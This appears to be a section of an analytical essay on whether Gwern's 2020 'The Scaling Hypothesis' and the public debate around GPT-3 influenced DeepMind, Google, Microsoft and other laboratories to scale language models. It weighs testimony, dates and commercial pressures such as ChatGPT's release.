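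The outsider may also be wrong, as Gwern was in October 2020 about how long DeepMind would hold out against scaling. Publishing lets other people correct the mistake, and commenters did bring up T5 and GShard when Gwern argued that Google didn't believe in scaling. But the people best able to correct it are the least free to do so. A DeepMind employee who knew about plans for Gopher could not have corrected Gwern without revealing them. Employees of such companies routinely say nothing about unreleased work, so Gwern could learn nothing from their silence.

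## What changed minds

An essay could affect a laboratory only if someone with a say over the budget read it and learned something that was not already clear from colleagues or from GPT-3 itself. Both sides of the dispute over publicity nevertheless assumed that public argument changes what people in the field do.

### Readers

Michael Nielsen's tweet of Gwern's comment had 126 likes and 29 reposts when people on LessWrong were arguing about whether the comment should spread, according to a participant in *Are we in an AI overhang?*. Jones's post spread more widely. It got its own discussion on Hacker News, and the technology site Slashdot picked it up the next day.

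Wide circulation didn't persuade many people. Many of the 85 comments under Slashdot's copy of *Are we in an AI overhang?* were dismissive. One commenter called GPT-3 a glorified auto-correct. Another guessed that it ran mainly on a large database and a complex grammar engine, and someone replied by quoting the GPT-3 paper. A third called LessWrong a cult. A few readers saw a use for such models, including one whose employer wanted software that could question callers and send them to the right department. Gwern also commented, complaining that the informed commenters must have left Slashdot long ago.

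Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* was far less popular than his account of buying drugs on Silk Road, an online black market. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Branwen says that the account drew hundreds of thousands of hits and that nothing else on his site has come near it.

The essay could still have been influential despite the small response. In May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote that scaling was still a minority view, that the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it and that many were extremely hostile. Yet by then DeepMind and Google Brain had both built models larger than GPT-3. A laboratory can scale up its models against the views of most of the field if a few people in charge want to. Convincing one director would have mattered more than every comment on Slashdot, and the number of likes doesn't show whether the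 essay did that.

### Arguments that came before the evidence

DeepMind had less to learn from Gwern than he supposed, because he had picked up part of the argument from Shane Legg, one of its founders. In the interview he recalls following the blog where Legg updated the extrapolations of Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. As Gwern remembers it, Legg expected a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030.

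DeepMind also had Geoffrey Irving's memo, which is the closest thing to a direct test of whether argument or demonstration changed minds. If Karen Hao is right that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind when a colleague's memo had not, an outsider's essay probably couldn't have persuaded it either. The memo may still have helped DeepMind react quickly once GPT-3 appeared.

Gwern read Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and dismissed as ludicrous their idea that a big enough computer would somehow produce the right algorithm. AlexNet made him wonder whether they had been right. Over the following years he watched datasets and models grow, and saw researchers move from training on one graphics chip to two and then eight. He treated GPT-3 as the crucial test, because its results should have been unimpressive if the scaling hypothesis was wrong. The chart of few-shot learning near the start of the GPT-3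 paper convinced him.

He accepted the argument about fifteen years after he first encountered it, mostly because of the evidence. But he knew from the argument what to look for, so each new result counted for or against a theory he already understood. *The Scaling Hypothesis* may have prepared readers in the same way, even if they finished it unconvinced in 2020. This effect would be very hard to detect, because those readers would later say that GPT-4 or ChatGPT had persuaded them.

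### The scaling papers

The measurements influenced the people who made them. *Just Pivot to AI* quotes Anthropic's account of its founders' work at OpenAI, which says their scaling laws partly justified the effort to train GPT-3.

Other people often ignored the same kind of evidence, and a published curve made little difference unless someone already wanted to extend it. Gwern thinks the Baidu team's 2017 paper should have been the most important of its year. In his view, researchers forgot about it because it had no immediate use and they were busy discussing transformers and AlphaZero. Baidu itself was slow to build on it.

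The GPT-3 paper was itself a demonstration, but mostly through tables and graphs. Gwern wrote in 2022 that people greeted it with "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model for moderate benchmark gains. Half a year later, it had won a best-paper award, and researchers were hurrying to say they had predicted it all along.

### GPT-3's interface

Gwern says that samples from GPT-3's interface had been wowing people for months by the time opinion turned. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also says that GPT-3 drew public notice only after OpenAI gave some people access to it, and warns that benchmark graphs give little feel for what working with the model is like. Since the GPT-3 paper and the interface offered evidence about the same model, this is a good reason to think that trying a system, or reading what it writes, persuades people more than its scores do.

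That explanation applies better to public opinion than to the laboratories. A research director at DeepMind could read the paper closely and didn't need to see a poem. The paper, the interface and the expanded essay all appeared between late May and July 2020, too close together to separate their effects by timing. DeepMind was gathering the text for Gopher by the autumn, and a decision made in August could have followed from any or all of them.

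### Commercial demand

Microsoft did not need GPT-3 or an essay about it to act. Kevin Scott sent his worried email about Google's products a year before either appeared.

By 2022 Google had the models, and Gwern now saw organisational constraints from above as a bigger obstacle than disbelief in scaling. Google Brain and DeepMind seemed unable to release public products, and their researchers kept leaving for start-ups that could. He expected the technology giants to keep using large models behind the scenes, to rank search results or answer questions, because they were too afraid of bad publicity to let people use the models directly.

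Commercial demand can therefore explain why a company would pay for a large model, but it didn't make Google sell one.

### ChatGPT

Gwern later called this his most important wrong prediction. He writes that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 created a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. He says the large tech companies panicked and removed all their guardrails, which is an exaggeration, since their chatbots still refuse many requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and told DeepMind to focus on a rival to ChatGPT, which became Gemini. Gwern says this ended the research on Gato, a DeepMind system that used one network for many tasks. He had expected a successor to Gato to be one of the main events of the following two years.

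Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, with a more convenient web page. He thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be, partly because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. Google already knew that large chat models were possible, because it had its own, LaMDA. ChatGPT showed that the public wanted them and that a competitor was willing to supply them.

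The effect on Meta is less clear. *Just Pivot to AI* gives no source for its claims that ChatGPT won over the company's AI researchers and that they had recently held internal meetings to sound the alarm. Meta had already released a model of GPT-3's size, so if the post is right, ChatGPT changed how far the researchers thought scaling would go, not whether they would pay for it. Gwern's account of Google also comes from outside the company, and both accounts are weaker evidence than Scott's email is for Microsoft.

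| Possible cause | Date | Decision it helps to explain | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling measurements | 2017 and January 2020 | OpenAI trains GPT-3 | Baidu had similar evidence and waited |
| A rival's products | By June 2019 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI | Nadella may already have wanted the deal |
| GPT-3 paper | May 2020 | DeepMind trains Gopher | The interface and the essay followed within weeks |
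| GPT-3 interface | June 2020 | Researchers and the public take notice | Few people had access |
| Gwern's and Jones's texts | July 2020 | Some individuals change their views | No budget decision traced to them |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Google merges its laboratories and builds Gemini | Google already had large models |

### Did GPT-3 start an arms race?

Gwern predicted in 2020 that GPT-3 would lead few organisations to change their research philosophies and was even less likely to start an arms race. The first prediction soon proved wrong, at least judged by spending, since DeepMind had a larger model than GPT-3 within months.

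It is harder to say whether an arms race began then. Gwern wrote in October 2025 that, roughly, it did. But he had also asked in the essay whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, and in his notes on the 2022 review he gave that label to ChatGPT, which came thirty months after the GPT-3 paper.

Both judgements can be right if one is about speed and the other about care. After GPT-3, laboratories in several countries built models of similar size, so they were at least moving faster. There is much less evidence that they took less care during those thirty months. Google was still cautious enough in May 2022 that Gwern predicted it would stay cautious. If his description of the panic is even partly right, the loss of caution came with ChatGPT. People had worried about this outcome when they asked for Gwern's comment to get less attention, and it came from a product whose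 makers hadn't expected much reaction.

### Testimony

Patel introduces Gwern in the 2024 interview as someone who has "deeply influenced the people building AGI". That claim needs evidence from the people he influenced, and the interview contains none. On his page for the episode, *Gwern*, Patel also claims that Gwern was among the first to see the scaling of language models coming, which is easy to check against the essay's date.

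In a 2025 question-and-answer session with Patel, Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said that Gwern had been "a big influence on all this for me". They were discussing why language models memorise so much and generalise so poorly, so he may not have had Gwern's 2020 essay in mind. His colleague Sholto Douglas said that people like them had read almost every blog that covers AI in depth, and that anything good would almost certainly get passed around on Twitter. An outsider's essay could therefore plausibly reach a laboratory, although Douglas was describing habits in 2025.

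Jones's testimony is better because it dates from July 2020 and concerns the texts themselves. He wrote that two of Gwern's comments had "kicked" him into comparing theories of AI with failed theories in physics, such as the idea that atoms are vortices. He was struck by how long one eminent person can keep promoting a theory as evidence accumulates against it. But by then he had published his warning about an overhang. He already believed in scaling before he read the comments, and they changed what he thought of the people who rejected it.

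Gwern makes only modest claims for himself. He says he wrote the essay because he was angry after reading the GPT-3 paper and then seeing people on Twitter say it showed how badly scaling worked. Asked about influencing the future, he said the influence of anyone outside a frontier laboratory or a handful of key roles "rounds off to 0", except through writing text for future models to learn from.

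Reports like Bricken's can establish that an essay reached someone who valued it, but not how often it changed a mind. Suppose a thousand laboratory employees read *The Scaling Hypothesis* and it persuaded twenty of them. Suppose instead that it persuaded none of them, but twenty whom GPT-3 had already convinced thought it expressed their new opinion well and later remembered it as the turning point. In both cases, twenty people would praise the essay and 980 would say nothing.

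Citation counts wouldn't reliably show whether Gwern's essay changed minds. Gwern complains that researchers' papers replace the true origin of their ideas with a nicer-sounding story. A researcher convinced by the essay would probably cite Kaplan and colleagues, who had the measurements, so a lack of citations is only weak evidence that the essay had no effect.

Documents from the time would be much better evidence. A budget request from August 2020 that repeated the argument in Gwern's essay would show that the essay had influence, and one that only described GPT-3's results would count against it. Forecasts would also help. OpenAI let people into the private beta gradually, so for a while some people had read the essay without using the model and others had used the model without reading the essay. Asking both groups for their odds on the scaling hypothesis, before and after they read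 the essay or used the model, would have given a measure of each effect, but only a rough one, because people who asked for early access were probably already more enthusiastic.

Comparing laboratories is a cruder test of the essay's influence. *The Scaling Hypothesis* presumably had fewer readers at Huawei, Inspur and Naver than at DeepMind, but all three announced models of GPT-3's scale before DeepMind did. GPT-3 and ordinary competition were apparently enough to lead companies with little contact with the forum debate to build such models. The comparison can't rule out that the essay brought DeepMind's decision forward by a few weeks.
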